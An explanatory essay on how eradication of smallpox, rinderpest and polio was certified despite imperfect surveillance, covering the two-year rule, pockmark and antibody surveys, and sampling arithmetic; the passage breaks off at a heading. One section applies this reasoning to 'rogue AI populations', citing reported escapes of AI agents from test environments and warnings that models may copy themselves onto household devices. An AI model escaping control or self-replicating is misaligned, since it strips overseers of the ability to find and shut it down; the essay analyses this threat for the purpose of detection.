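# Certifying eradication when surveillance is imperfect: smallpox, rinderpest, polio and rogue AI

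## What it means to certify that a disease is gone

Certification of eradication is the formal judgement that an infection no longer spreads anywhere in the world. International bodies have made that judgement for smallpox, rinderpest (a viral plague of cattle) and two of the three types of wild poliovirus. Governments act on these judgements. Once they accepted that smallpox was gone, they could stop vaccinating their populations and requiring travellers to be vaccinated. Each new generation then grew up without protection against the virus, so a wrong judgement would have done great harm.

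The absence of a disease is harder to prove than its presence, which a single confirmed case establishes. Searches that find nothing, however many, cannot rule out an infection in a village that nobody visited, or in a person who looked healthy when the visitor came. No health service can examine every person, let alone every cow and wild buffalo. Certifiers must therefore rely on searches that found nothing, so they need to know how good those searches were.

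### The terms

*Eradication* is the permanent, worldwide end of an infection's natural transmission; smallpox is the usual example. *Elimination* is the end of transmission in one country or region. Britain had no endemic (constantly present) smallpox after 1934, but travellers from the Indian subcontinent brought the disease back several times. A country that has eliminated an infection has to guard against its return for as long as it survives elsewhere.

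A certificate of eradication states that a disease has stopped spreading, and it doesn't cover stored stocks of the agent. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* sets out the terms that public health experts discussed at the 1997 Dahlem Workshop. Countries must keep up their precautions after elimination but can drop them after eradication. Extinction goes further and means that the agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory. Dowdle had no example of it. The smallpox programme deliberately stopped at eradication, although some experts had urged it to destroy every stock of variola virus, which causes the disease. According to *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of the campaign's official history, people could verify that human transmission had ended, but nobody could have enforced the destruction of virus in every laboratory freezer in the world.

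Usage of the word "eradication" varies. The smallpox experts held that it could apply only to a continent or more, because the disease crossed borders so easily. About a year after the Dahlem Workshop, a conference group wanted to replace "elimination" with "regional eradication". CDC, the US public health agency, published the group's report.

*Certification* is a formal judgement by an independent body that eradication or elimination has happened. For example, the Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication certified in 2015 that wild poliovirus type 2 had been eradicated. *Surveillance* is the organised, continuing search for cases or other traces of an infection. It can involve nurses reporting every suspicious rash or laboratories testing sewage. The UK government's *Global Polio Eradication programme* page describes routine environmental surveillance of this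 second kind for poliovirus in England.

*Surveillance sensitivity* is the probability that surveillance would detect the infection in a given period if it were present at a stated level. If a country's clinics would notice nine in ten outbreaks of a hundred cases within a year, their yearly sensitivity is 90% for outbreaks of that size. It may be close to zero for an outbreak of three cases, so a sensitivity figure means little without the level it applies to. *Design prevalence* is the lowest level of infection that a survey or surveillance system has to be able to detect. If vets plan a cattle survey to find rinderpest when at least one herd in a hundred has it, the design prevalence is 1% of herds, and a clean result does not rule out infection in one herd in ten thousand. *Silent circulation* is transmission that continues without anyone detecting a case. Poliovirus multiplies in the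 intestine and paralyses only a small share of the people who carry it, so it can pass from child to child through a district for months before a paralysed child reaches a doctor.

### How much silence is worth

Suppose two towns each report to the health ministry that they had no smallpox this year. In the first, health workers visited every house several times during the year, examined everyone there, asked about rashes among the neighbours, and sent samples from doubtful cases to a laboratory. The second town has no clinic and no health workers visited, so a family with a sick child would have had nobody to tell.

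Both towns report zero cases. If smallpox were spreading in both, the workers in the first town would almost certainly have found it, but the second town would still have reported zero. The second town's report therefore gives the ministry no evidence about whether smallpox is there. Finding no cases is evidence that the disease is absent only to the extent that surveillance would have found it if it were present.

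Certifiers who accept this rule have to examine the search as well as its result. A country that wanted smallpox certification had to describe how well its surveillance could detect suspected cases, and independent experts from abroad then came to check. For polio type 2, the certifying commission could point to nearly 2 million suitable samples that accredited laboratories had tested since 1999 without finding the virus, according to a commission report available from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI, 2024), which runs the campaign. These negative tests are useful evidence because each one records a search for the virus.

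Time can make up for some weakness in the search. A chain of smallpox infections needs new people to infect, so one that lasted for years would have produced many hundreds of cases, and even in the second town a passing trader would eventually have noticed the scarred faces. The reliability of a smallpox certificate therefore depended on both the time since the last known case and the intensity of surveillance, according to *The Certification of Eradication*, and a less sensitive system was good enough where many years had passed. The programme settled on a minimum wait of two years. Waiting helps much less when most carriers look healthy, because the infection could spread unnoticed in the second town for a long time.

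None of this amounts to proof, and officials have sometimes said so in writing. In 1971 WHO's expert committee on smallpox asked for two years without a known case before an end to transmission was "considered probable". *Infection with rinderpest virus*, a chapter of the World Organisation for Animal Health's animal health code, bases the 2011 announcement of eradication on evidence of "no significant risk" that the virus remains in animals. The polio commission concluded without qualification that the virus was gone. A commission that signs such a statement has decided to treat a small remaining probability that the virus survives as zero, which may be quite reasonable but does not follow from the search results alone.

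### Smallpox, rinderpest and polio

Smallpox was the easiest of the three to see. It caused fever and then a rash of pustules, which left many survivors with pitted scars. It passed directly from person to person and had no animal host. People who caught it without symptoms were rare and did not pass it on, and the virus did not lie latent in the body. For these reasons the 1971 committee could treat the absence of visible cases as the absence of the disease, which would be impossible with tuberculosis or plague. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia on 26 October 1977. An outbreak in Birmingham, England, in August and September 1978 was linked to virus in a university laboratory, and the certifying commission treated it like an importation. On 8 May 1980 the delegates of all 155 member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) accepted the commission's conclusion that smallpox was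 gone worldwide.

Rinderpest gave cattle a fever, mouth sores, discharge from the nose and eyes and severe diarrhoea, and often killed them within 10 to 15 days. It could kill every animal in a highly susceptible herd, while sheep, goats and many wild species showed only mild signs, according to PreventionWeb's *Rinderpest (Animal)*. The virus spread by direct or close indirect contact, and infected animals began to shed it a day or two before the fever, according to WOAH. Some strains caused only mild disease in cattle, as did infection in some breeds, and these cases were hard to detect. WOAH's code therefore counts any infected animal as a case, even if it has no signs, which is a wider definition than the smallpox programme needed.

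The last animals known to have had rinderpest were buffalo in Kenya's Meru National Park in 2001, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *No rest between eradication campaigns* (2011). In 2003 cattle fell ill in Kenya's Garissa district, and inconclusive laboratory work left officials unable to determine whether rinderpest was the cause. That doubt is smaller than it looks if people were searching well in that part of Africa, because an outbreak that kept spreading would have had eight years to be detected before the declaration. Vaccination ended in 2006, according to UN News' *UN declares deadly cattle plague eradicated after global campaign*. On 25 May 2011 WOAH's delegates recognised all 198 countries with susceptible animals as free of the disease, according to CIDRAP News' *OIE declares rinderpest eradicated* (2011) (OIE was then WOAH's abbreviation). The UN's Food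 and Agriculture Organization made its own declaration at its conference that summer, and the proceedings are in its *Declaration of global freedom from rinderpest* (2013).

Polio mostly affects children under five. The virus spreads mainly when traces of one person's faeces reach another's mouth, and it can move from the intestine into the nervous system and cause incurable paralysis. In 1988 it paralysed 350,000 children in 125 countries, according to GPEI's *Polio Today* (2025). Wild poliovirus comes in three types, which cause identical symptoms but are separate viruses, so the campaign has to eradicate each one. Type 2 was last found in 1999 in Aligarh, in northern India, and the commission declared it eradicated on 20 September 2015, according to GPEI's *Global eradication of wild poliovirus type 2 declared* (2015). Type 3 was last found in northern Nigeria in November 2012. Its eradication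 certificate, reproduced in PAHO's *Polio Weekly Bulletin (42)* (2019), is dated 17 October 2019, and GPEI announced the eradication publicly a week later in *Two out of three wild poliovirus strains eradicated* (2019). Type 1 still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Afghanistan had confirmed 42 cases for 2026 by late October, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026), and Pakistan had reported 11 by the start of December, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026).

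The interval between the last known case and the declaration was two and a half years for smallpox, ten for rinderpest, sixteen for polio type 2 and seven for type 3. Each declaration came when a commission was ready, or needed, to judge, and the infection had disappeared at some earlier time that nobody observed. The intervals therefore don't rank how hard each absence was to establish. For example, the polio commission declared type 2 gone in 2015 partly because countries were about to withdraw the type 2 component of the oral vaccine, and a declaration was one of the conditions for withdrawal. That vaccine contains weakened live virus, which very rarely causes polio.

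### The mosquito registry and the malaria register

Certification began with efforts to eradicate the mosquito *Aedes aegypti*. Early in the twentieth century the Rockefeller Foundation hoped to eradicate yellow fever, but in the mid-1930s researchers realised that animals carried the virus, which made the goal untenable. Encouraged by Brazil's success in 1940 against an imported African malaria mosquito, health officials in the Americas turned instead to *Aedes aegypti*, which spread yellow fever in towns. To judge whether a country had got rid of the insect, the Pan American Health Organization drew up the first certification procedures in 1954 and issued them in definitive form in 1971. They required at least a year without the mosquito, during which three surveys had to confirm its absence. The organization supplied the technical staff for the last survey, and if that also found nothing,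 it entered the country on its registry.

WHO launched its malaria programme in 1955, and in 1960 the World Health Assembly asked for an official register of areas from which malaria had gone. When a government applied, WHO sent an evaluation team that relied heavily on briefings from the country's own experts but did not include them. The team reviewed data from three consecutive years in which nobody had found evidence of transmission. The country also had to go without general mosquito control for the last two of those years, presumably because an absence of malaria during spraying may show only that spraying works. Once spraying stops, any remaining infection has a chance to spread and be noticed.

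WHO learned from both schemes that outside experts could not establish a country's status on their own. They had to rely on the national authorities' records and check their quality in the field. The smallpox programme kept this arrangement. In 1962 WHO's Director-General suggested three smallpox-free years after a satisfactory vaccination programme as the test of eradication, and *The Certification of Eradication* says this figure probably came from malaria. Worldwide eradication was never a realistic aim for the mosquito or for malaria, but every country was going to stop vaccinating once smallpox was judged to be gone. The programme therefore wanted assessors who were independent of both WHO and the government they were assessing.

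### Rogue AI populations

A *rogue AI population* consists of copies of an AI system that run, or could start running, outside any human's control and that can make further copies. As with an infection, a few surviving copies could be enough to start the spread again. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, said such a population might begin when a system finds a way to run on outside hardware and nobody can switch it off, perhaps because the people paying for the machines do not know it is there. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, was more sceptical in the same article and blamed lax security for that summer's escapes of AI agents from test environments. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models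 could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reported a warning from the AI company Anthropic in October 2026 that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves between devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes, with no central point to shut off. Suppose engineers tried to remove a rogue AI population and, after a while, found no more running copies. That result would resemble the report from the first town if they were searching a data centre where they could inspect every machine, and the report from the second if the population had spread across millions of household devices that nobody inspects. They would also have to consider any *dormant copy*, which is stored and not running but could start later. The smallpox commission could leave frozen virus out of its claim because the virus stays in the freezer until a person lets it out, but the same is not obviously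 true of a file on a computer.

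## Searching for visible cases: smallpox and the two-year rule

The smallpox commissions based their verdicts on searches for people with a rash or scars from one. These searches would work only if the virus could not survive in people or animals that looked healthy.

### Why every chain of infection was visible

Smallpox met that condition, since it had no animal host, did not spread from people without symptoms and did not lie latent. If it had also infected animals, human cases could have stopped for years while the virus kept spreading among them, as yellow fever does among monkeys. If it had lain latent, a survivor could have started a new chain of infection long after recovering. The chickenpox virus, for example, stays in the nerves and can return decades later as shingles, from which a child can catch chickenpox. Everyone in a chain of smallpox infections, by contrast, had recently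 been visibly ill.

Monkeypox made it harder to check that smallpox had no animal host. People in the forests of western and central Africa occasionally catch this related virus from animals, and doctors could not tell its rash from a smallpox rash. But laboratories could tell the two viruses apart, and monkeypox did not spread through communities as smallpox did.

The virus could also survive for a time outside the body. In Afghanistan and Pakistan, variolators deliberately infected people with material from smallpox scabs, which usually caused a milder illness and protected them afterwards, and they stored scabs for later use. *Certification by International Commissions*, another chapter of the official history, attributes 47 of Afghanistan's 237 outbreaks between 1970 and 1973 to variolation. A variolator with a store of live virus could have restarted transmission after years without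 a case, and a search for sick people would not have found the store. Health workers therefore traced variolators and sent their material to laboratories. No Afghan sample collected after 1970 contained live virus. Nine samples from Pakistan contained poxvirus particles, but none of them would grow. One Afghan variolator said that the scabs he kept buried in a screw-capped container were good for ten years, then admitted that he added fresh material every year. The commission that visited Afghanistan in November 1976 thought an outbreak from old scabs unlikely but could not exclude it. Afghanistan had no cases in the three years between that visit and the worldwide verdict.

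### The two-year rule

In 1967 a WHO scientific group chose the two-year period without much discussion, and *The Certification of Eradication* calls the figure arbitrary. The expert committee justified it in 1971 by noting that countries with reasonably effective surveillance had been able to find any remaining pockets of infection within 12 months of the apparent end of transmission. Two years was therefore twice the longest delay the committee expected.

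Experience in Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria supported the committee. Health workers there discovered outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped, and even the longest delay was only a third of the 104 weeks in the rule. Once smallpox had gone from the Indian subcontinent, the staff of WHO's Smallpox Eradication unit believed that one year would be enough wherever active searches continued, but they kept to two years.

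*Certification of 29 Countries in Africa and Asia*, also part of the official history, describes an outbreak in Malawi that the health service missed altogether. Malawi had reported its supposed last case in December 1969. In April 1972, 28 months later, the WHO epidemiologist Ziaul Islam found 48 people with smallpox scars in a remote part of the south. They had caught the disease between April 1970 and February 1971, up to 14 months after the supposed last case, and the outbreak had then died out by itself. Declaring Malawi free of smallpox two years after December 1969 would have been correct, but only by luck, because surveillance had missed at least 48 cases.

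A later survey in the same area found a scarred girl and two other possible cases, who said they had fallen ill in September 1972. Nobody ever established what illness they had had. The investigators decided that dates given by illiterate villagers were unreliable and that smallpox had ended in 1971. Their reasoning is not wholly satisfying, since elsewhere the programme relied on villagers' memories for the same kind of date. The doubt did little harm in practice, because the international commission did not reach Malawi until March 1978, more than five years after the latest possible date.

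In Malawi and elsewhere, the programme relied on a long wait to make up for poor surveillance, because a chain of infection that lasted for years would have produced hundreds of cases. If a country's clinics noticed only one case in fifty, they would probably miss an outbreak in a single family, but their chance of missing all of 300 cases would be 0.98^300, or about one in 400. Clinics that noticed half of all cases would reach the same level of assurance after about nine cases, and so would need a much shorter wait.

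The calculation assumes that each case has a separate chance of being noticed, so it fails if all 300 are in a district that no health worker visits. The smallpox staff answered that the virus would soon run out of people to infect in thinly populated country, and that large numbers of cases could not go unobserved in a town crowded enough to sustain it. Experience on isolated Pacific islands supported the claim about thinly populated country. That claim was less secure for nomads in the Ogaden desert of eastern Ethiopia, where epidemiologists found that the mild form of smallpox could persist for many months in fairly small groups.

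### House-to-house searches, rewards and rumours

In the last countries to eliminate smallpox, health workers searched from house to house. India held three nationwide searches between October 1975 and November 1976, covering some 110 million households. The last used about 115,000 searchers, who asked about anyone with fever and a rash. Such searches could find people who were ill at the time and earlier illnesses that the household or its neighbours remembered and were willing to mention.

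WHO insisted that the searches be checked. Each month, separate teams revisited as many as 10% of the places searched, choosing them at random. After India's final search, assessors revisited 107,409 villages and concluded that searchers had been to 97% of them. They also questioned about three million households, of which 86% had seen a searcher, up from 79% in the spring. These checks could establish that a searcher had come, but not that a frightened family, or a health officer who expected punishment for an outbreak in his area, had told the truth.

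Rewards were offered partly to stop officials from concealing cases. The idea came from Indonesia, where local officials had suppressed reports because they feared blame for failing to control the disease. Offering money for a confirmed case showed that the government wanted to hear of cases, and it gave junior staff a reason to bypass a superior who kept quiet. India raised its reward in steps from 10 rupees to 1,000, worth about US$100 at the time. In 1978 WHO offered US$1,000 to the first person anywhere to report a confirmed case spread from person to person. Reports came in from many countries, including France and the United States, but all were false alarms and nobody collected the reward.

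An unclaimed reward is good evidence only if people knew about it, so assessors asked whether they did. In India's last search, 83% of the households questioned knew of the reward. Because the amount changed from time to time, the figure a villager gave also showed how recently the campaign had reached him. Health officials in western Africa discussed a reward in 1975 but decided against one, so they lacked this evidence.

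India also introduced the rumour register in 1974. Health offices recorded every suspected smallpox case in it, and later every case of fever with a rash, and qualified staff investigated each entry. In 1976 the Indian registers recorded 1,951,487 cases, of which about 862,000 were chickenpox, 520,000 were measles and none was smallpox. The registers also gave a rough measure of how much people reported without a special search. Active searches produced 60% of the entries, and most of the rest came from routine village visits, members of the public and other reporting channels. A register with few entries would have suggested that people were not reporting rashes.

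### Scars

A house-to-house search mostly finds people who are ill that month. Scars let investigators look back several years. Smallpox had a severe form, variola major, which killed a fifth or more of its victims in Asia, and a mild form, variola minor, which killed about one in a hundred. About 70% of those who survived Asian variola major kept permanent pockmarks on the face, and the rate was slightly lower in parts of Africa. Survey teams counted anyone with at least five depressed facial scars, each 2 millimetres or more across, as a probable past case, since chickenpox seldom left that many. They then asked when the illness had occurred.

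The teams concentrated on children, because their scars were more likely to be recent. If smallpox had stopped in a district in 1970, a survey in 1976 should find some scarred ten-year-olds and no scarred four-year-olds. The scarred ten-year-olds showed that the team could recognise pockmarks and was looking properly. A team that found no scars in a place that had once had smallpox had probably searched badly. The age of the youngest scarred child also put a limit on the date of the last cases without relying on anyone's memory. The method was weakest among the very young, since children infected in their first few years scarred less often.

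In Burma, the control cast doubt on a national survey. In 1977 national teams examined 1.97 million children aged 5 to 14 and reported no pockmarks. The international commission then examined about 58,000 people of all ages and found 399 with pockmarks, 14 of them under 14 years old. Burma's last outbreak had been in 1969, so some older children were likely to have scars. If the commission's sample was at all typical, the national teams should have found several hundred scarred children. Their survey was therefore very weak evidence that smallpox had gone. *Certification by International Commissions* suggests that the teams may have misunderstood what counted as a pockmark. The commission certified Burma based on its own survey and the other records.

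Pockmark surveys did not work for variola minor. A follow-up study in Somalia found five or more facial scars in only 7% of patients a year after recovery. A hundred missed cases would therefore have left about seven scarred survivors, compared with about seventy for variola major, or fewer if many of those patients had died. Investigators did not use pockmark surveys in Brazil, Ethiopia and Somalia, where only the mild form had recently occurred.

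### Chickenpox and the laboratory

Where scars were no help, health workers looked for chickenpox instead. Doctors and villagers sometimes confused it with variola minor, and the programme reasoned that a system able to find most chickenpox cases would find smallpox too. Finding chickenpox showed that the searchers were capable, as finding old scars did in a pockmark survey. During one nationwide search, Pakistan paid searchers a rupee for each case they visited and recorded. Deaths attracted special attention because chickenpox rarely kills.

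Madagascar reported 187 chickenpox deaths in 1974, up from 26 the year before. In one province in 1976, almost 1% of chickenpox patients had apparently died. That is about the death rate of variola minor, but it could also have meant that there were cases of variola major among many true cases of chickenpox. The Global Commission, which WHO had set up to judge the worldwide evidence, postponed its decision on the country, and Islam went there in February 1979 to read the original records. He found measles deaths entered as chickenpox, typing errors, and cases of illness recorded on death forms because the proper forms had run out. He could not explain some of the figures. His corrected total for 1974 was 8 deaths. The commission accepted this and certified Madagascar by post, so WHO never carried out the pockmark survey it had planned as a further check.

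The last resort in a doubtful case was to test a sample of scab or blister fluid. WHO sent these samples to laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow, which received 288 in 1974, 4,650 in 1978 and 4,280 in 1979. None of the samples collected after October 1977 contained smallpox virus.

A negative laboratory result could mean that the specimen was spoiled or the technician was poor. Investigators in Indonesia checked the technicians by slipping in samples from vaccination sores, which contain vaccinia, the live virus used in smallpox vaccine. Technicians who could grow vaccinia could also grow smallpox virus. Ethiopian field staff accidentally ran a similar test when they lifted scabs with needles already used for vaccination, and the laboratories found vaccinia. Spoiled specimens were a harder problem. In most batches the laboratories saw chickenpox virus in only a quarter or a third of the samples,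 because its particles often broke up on the journey. But smallpox particles were much tougher, and samples from smallpox patients nearly always tested positive, so failing to find chickenpox virus did not mean that smallpox virus would have been lost too.

Most of these figures come from people who had a stake in the result. Donald Henderson and Isao Arita, who headed the Smallpox Eradication unit in turn, and Frank Fenner, who chaired the Global Commission, co-wrote the official history with others. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) criticises the official history for using WHO's archives selectively and for neglecting national workers and the years before 1967, but does not dispute the certification data. The history's detailed reporting of the failures in Burma and Malawi is some reassurance. The lack of any known naturally occurring case since 1977 is better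 reassurance, although it cannot show whether the searches were thorough or the commissions were lucky.

### Western Africa: would anyone have noticed?

In March and April 1976, an international commission had to judge fifteen countries in western Africa where the search had largely lapsed. The last known case there was in Nigeria in May 1970. With American support, health workers kept up intensive surveillance until 1972, but then the staff moved to other jobs and many records disappeared.

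*The Certification of Eradication* argues that the ordinary health services would still have noticed smallpox. They had detected human monkeypox in 1970 and afterwards. Local staff had learned of outbreaks of serious and unusual diseases such as Lassa fever and Ebola within six months, and central health officials had learned of them within twelve. The paper reasons that such services would surely have known about smallpox within a year, and six years had passed.

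The Ebola example does not fit because the first known outbreaks began in Sudan and Zaire in mid-1976, outside the fifteen countries and after the commission had signed its verdict. At best, it is later evidence about similar health services nearby. Lassa fever did occur in western Africa, but it drew attention because it killed hospital patients and the nurses who cared for them. A smallpox outbreak in a village without a clinic might not have been noticed.

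Monkeypox is the most promising of the three, because it looks like smallpox and the cases were few and in remote places. The fifteen countries had eight known cases between 1970 and 1976, but the official history's list of laboratory results places all eight in 1970 and 1971, when the American-supported programme was still running. From January 1972 to April 1976 the same countries sent 75 specimens to the Atlanta laboratory, and none contained monkeypox virus. Zaire continued its active searches and kept finding monkeypox every year. Monkeypox may have been more common there, but the western African cases provide evidence about the strong surveillance of 1970 and 1971 and hardly any about the weak surveillance that followed.

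Another defect of a list of noticed outbreaks is that nobody can say what share of all outbreaks it includes, since the others left no record. Malawi's 48 cases would also have gone unrecorded if Islam had not found the scars by chance.

The commission's verdict was sound mainly because of the pockmark survey, which did not depend on the clinics. Henderson had proposed it, reasoning that two-thirds of any recent victims would still have scars and that most would be children, many of whom could be examined at school. The method could work in western Africa because the region had had only variola major. Teams examined 6.5 million people, about one in nineteen of the population. They found more than 8,000 with pockmarks, almost all from smallpox before 1971, and none among the 1.6 million children below school age.

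Suppose that 500 people had caught smallpox unnoticed after 1971. Some 330 of them would have had scars, and if they had lived all over the region, the teams should have examined about 17 of them. The survey would have been less likely to detect a cluster in one remote district, because the teams left out small and inaccessible villages, assuming that a continuing epidemic would have reached the larger ones. The quality of the work also varied. In Mauritania, which had reported 76 cases in 1966, the teams examined 63,382 children and found no scars, so the survey there provided no evidence that they could recognise one. Together with the six years, the results made a continuing epidemic very unlikely. A smaller outbreak like Malawi's may well have gone unseen, but it would have died out before the commission arrived.

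### The Horn of Africa

In Ethiopia, Somalia, Kenya and Djibouti the investigators had few of these advantages. Recent cases were variola minor, so scars were nearly useless as evidence. Nomads and refugees crossed the borders constantly, and Ethiopia and Somalia were at war over the Ogaden. Ethiopia's last known case occurred in August 1976, and the world's last in the Somali town of Merca in October 1977. WHO set the target date for certification at 26 October 1979, two years to the day after the Merca patient's rash appeared and the earliest date the two-year rule allowed. *The Completion of Global Certification* describes how the four countries tried to compensate with a more intensive search than any before.

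Ethiopia first planned for teams to visit each of some 20,000 farmers' associations, cooperatives of 500 to 1,000 people, four times a year. In practice, teams visited some associations many times and others once or never. After two members of the future commission visited in June 1978, the government and WHO agreed to replace the repeated partial searches with a single thorough one. Between November 1978 and April 1979, searchers reached 20,322 of the 20,828 associations. They gathered information, directly or through neighbours, on about 20 million people, two-thirds of the population. Their supervisors investigated 7,260 cases of fever with a rash and found no smallpox.

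Teams also went back to the sites of the last outbreaks in 64 of the 99 districts that had recently had the disease. These visits directly tested the earlier surveillance, and the teams found two outbreaks that nobody had recorded. Both dated from before August 1976, so neither changed the date of the last case. War and resettlement kept the teams out of the other 35 districts, most of them in Eritrea and the Ogaden.

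The Ogaden mattered most, because the virus had spread from there into Somalia in 1976. About 1.4 million people lived in the desert, most of them nomads. Guerrillas kidnapped a WHO epidemiologist in June 1977, and in July the Somali army overran the area and the Ethiopian teams had to leave. Arita, who had succeeded Henderson, then arranged searches from the Somali side. Local searchers, many of whom had worked for the Ethiopian programme, visited 599 villages and 383 watering-places and followed up 219 rumours. They probably exaggerated the number of rumours, since suspected cases kept them in work, but over-reporting is safer than under-reporting. When an Egyptian epidemiologist, Mohamed El Naggar, got permission to enter, his 20 searchers visited 33,000 houses in the two districts that worried WHO most. Independent assessors found that the searchers had reached 94.6% of the houses, although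 only 51% of households knew about the reward.

One result from the Ogaden remained unexplained. Laboratories saw a few poxvirus particles in 4 of 151 specimens. Two grew vaccinia, evidently from dirty vaccination needles, and an epidemiologist traced the third to a patient who clearly did not have smallpox. Nobody could find the fourth patient, who had given the sample in July 1977 in El Kere, the district of Ethiopia's last known case. No virus grew from it, and searchers who combed the district from August 1977 to March 1978 found no smallpox. After the Ethiopian army returned that March, fighting again prevented normal surveillance in much of the desert, and WHO had to rely partly on what people brought out of the area.

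Those people passed through places where the search was much denser. Somalia held six nationwide searches in 1978 and three in 1979, and investigated more than 31,000 cases of fever with a rash. In spring 1979 assessments, 74% of nomads said they had seen a searcher. In northern Kenya, teams covered 440,000 people and checked all but 3 of 242 rumours. Djibouti, which had taken in 10,000 to 20,000 refugees from the Ogaden, was searched twice in full. Saudi doctors examined pilgrims from the region during the 1977 Mecca pilgrimage. A chain of smallpox infections confined to the closed parts of the desert would have had to miss all of these people for as long as two years.

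In 1978 and 1979 the four countries sent WHO's laboratories 6,671 specimens, and none contained smallpox virus. Four commissions with 20 members toured the region in October 1979, using planes and helicopters to reach parts of Ethiopia that had no usable roads. They met in Nairobi and announced their verdict on 26 October, the date WHO had chosen.

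## Sampling for antibodies: rinderpest and infections without clear signs

The smallpox programme could search for rashes and scars because every chain of infection included visibly sick people. Rinderpest was that easy to see only in its most severe form, in cattle that had never been exposed to the virus. Where it had circulated for years among partly vaccinated cattle, it tended to be mild and its signs came and went, according to *Surveillance for Rinderpest*, the OIE (now WOAH) standard for countries seeking recognition as free of the disease.

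Vaccination itself may have favoured the mild strains. In a herd where most animals are immune, the virus meets few that it can infect, so a strain that kills a cow within days may never reach another, while one that leaves her walking and grazing has more time to spread. Richard Kock, a vet who ran wildlife surveillance in eastern Africa for an African Union programme, suspected that this had happened there, where blanket vaccination of cattle had missed many remote herds (Kock 2006, *PACE Epidemiology Unit Wildlife Final Report*). He admitted that the evidence of mild disease in partly vaccinated cattle came from experiments and not from the field.

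Roeder and Rich (2009) report in *The Global Effort to Eradicate Rinderpest* that mild strains of the virus periodically became more virulent, particularly when they reached distant herds with no immunity. A count of sick cattle could therefore miss the infections that would start the next epidemic.

Sources disagree about whether infected wild animals showed clear signs. According to the OIE's standard, infection generally passed without clear signs in various wild species, particularly antelopes, but Roeder and Rich write that wild animals generally fell acutely ill and often died. The severity probably depended on the species and on how many animals were already immune. Rinderpest killed some 60% of the buffalo in and around Kenya's Tsavo National Park in 1994 and 1995, yet Kock found that it could pass through a partly immune buffalo population without obvious deaths or illness.

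### Cattle born after vaccination

An animal that survived rinderpest had antibodies in its blood for life but did not keep carrying the virus. A blood test could therefore reveal an old infection, as pockmarks did for smallpox, even in an animal that had never looked ill. The OIE's standard assumed that any continuing transmission, even of mild infections, would leave antibodies that a survey could find.

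The vaccine contained live, weakened rinderpest virus, so it left antibodies just as infection did. No approved test could tell a vaccinated cow from one that had recovered from the disease. Scientists designed vaccines with a marker that a blood test could recognise, but none came into general use. While vets were still vaccinating, a positive test meant very little. Vaccination also hid outbreaks that people might otherwise have noticed. A country therefore had to stop vaccinating before it could find out whether stopping was safe. Many governments were reluctant to stop, and some in Africa and Asia went on vaccinating for years after the virus had left their territory.

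After vaccination stopped, older cattle kept their vaccine antibodies, so a country had to wait for a generation of unvaccinated animals to grow up. Calves also take in antibodies with their mother's first milk, and the standard test could detect these until the calf was almost a year old. Vets therefore needed to sample cattle that were more than a year old but born after the last vaccination.

Few herders could document their animals' ages, so vets estimated age from the teeth. OIE's rule of thumb was that cattle with a single pair of permanent front teeth were between 21 and 36 months old. Cattle of that age were too old to have their mothers' antibodies and, if vaccination had stopped at least three years earlier, too young to have been vaccinated. Asian buffalo get these teeth later, so for them vaccination had to have stopped at least four years earlier. OIE named mistakes about age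 as the most common source of error in these surveys. Most such mistakes would have caused false alarms, because a calf or an old vaccinated cow could test positive in a country with no rinderpest.

A two-year-old animal without antibodies is evidence about the last two years at most, and only about the places where it has grazed. Countries therefore repeated their surveys each year with a new group of animals.

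### How many herds to test

The OIE required each year's sample to give a 95% chance of finding rinderpest if it was present in 1% of herds and in 5% of the animals within an infected herd. These percentages, called design prevalences, determined the size of the survey.

Suppose that one herd in a hundred is infected and that vets always recognise an infected herd when they test it. A herd picked at random has a 99% chance of being uninfected. The chance that *n* such herds are all uninfected is 0.99^n, and the survey is large enough when this falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives

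n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.01) ≈ 298.1

so vets must test 299 herds, which OIE rounded to 300. The number hardly depends on how many herds the country has, as long as there are many more than 300.

Vets could miss infection in a herd by happening to sample only uninfected animals. If 5% of the animals have antibodies, vets need to sample 59 for a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, by the same formula with 0.05 in place of 0.01. The probability that a randomly chosen herd leads to a detection is then 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.0095. The required number of herds becomes ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0095), or about 314. At 59 animals each, that comes to more than 18,000 blood samples a year.

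Few African veterinary services could have managed this. In its 2001 manual *Performance indicators for rinderpest surveillance*, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helped laboratories run the blood tests, asked for 4,500 samples a year from at least 300 herds, or about 15 per herd. If 5% of a herd's animals had antibodies, 15 samples would include one of them only 54% of the time, and vets would need 557 herds to keep the overall chance of detecting infection at 95%. The smaller survey is more defensible if infection usually spread widely within a herd. If a fifth of the animals had antibodies, 15 samples would find at least one positive 96% of the time. Such wide spread is a reasonable assumption for a virulent strain, but less so for a mild one in a herd with many immune animals.

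OIE allowed countries to test fewer animals per herd if they compensated by testing more herds. Its sampling manual, the *Guide to epidemiological surveillance for rinderpest* (1998), notes that a good balance between the two can greatly reduce the number of samples. In the example above, taking 15 samples from each of 557 herds requires about 8,400 samples, less than half the original number. Testing one animal per herd would reduce the total to about 6,000, but vets would have to visit that many herds, and travel was often the largest cost.

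A survey of this kind could find no infection even when many herds were infected. In a country with 20,000 herds, 1% is 200 herds. If only 50 were infected, a survey that tested 299 herds with a perfect test would miss them all 47% of the time. A 95% chance of detecting infection also does not mean that, after a clean survey, there is a 95% probability that the country is free of it. OIE partly addressed the problem of missed infection by applying its standard separately to each *stratum*, a population of animals that mixed with one another and were kept in a similar way. If nomads owned a tenth of a country's herds, and only their cattle were infected, a single national survey would test about 30 of their herds, while a survey by strata would test about 300.

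The arithmetic also assumes that every herd has the same chance of selection. Where the authorities had a list of herds, they could choose from it with random numbers. Elsewhere they could pick random points on a map and visit the nearest herd, but this works only if herds are evenly spread. An isolated herd is the nearest one to more points than a herd in a crowded valley, so herds in crowded areas are selected too rarely. OIE's remedy was to sample herds within a fixed distance of each point.

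### Buffalo as sentinels

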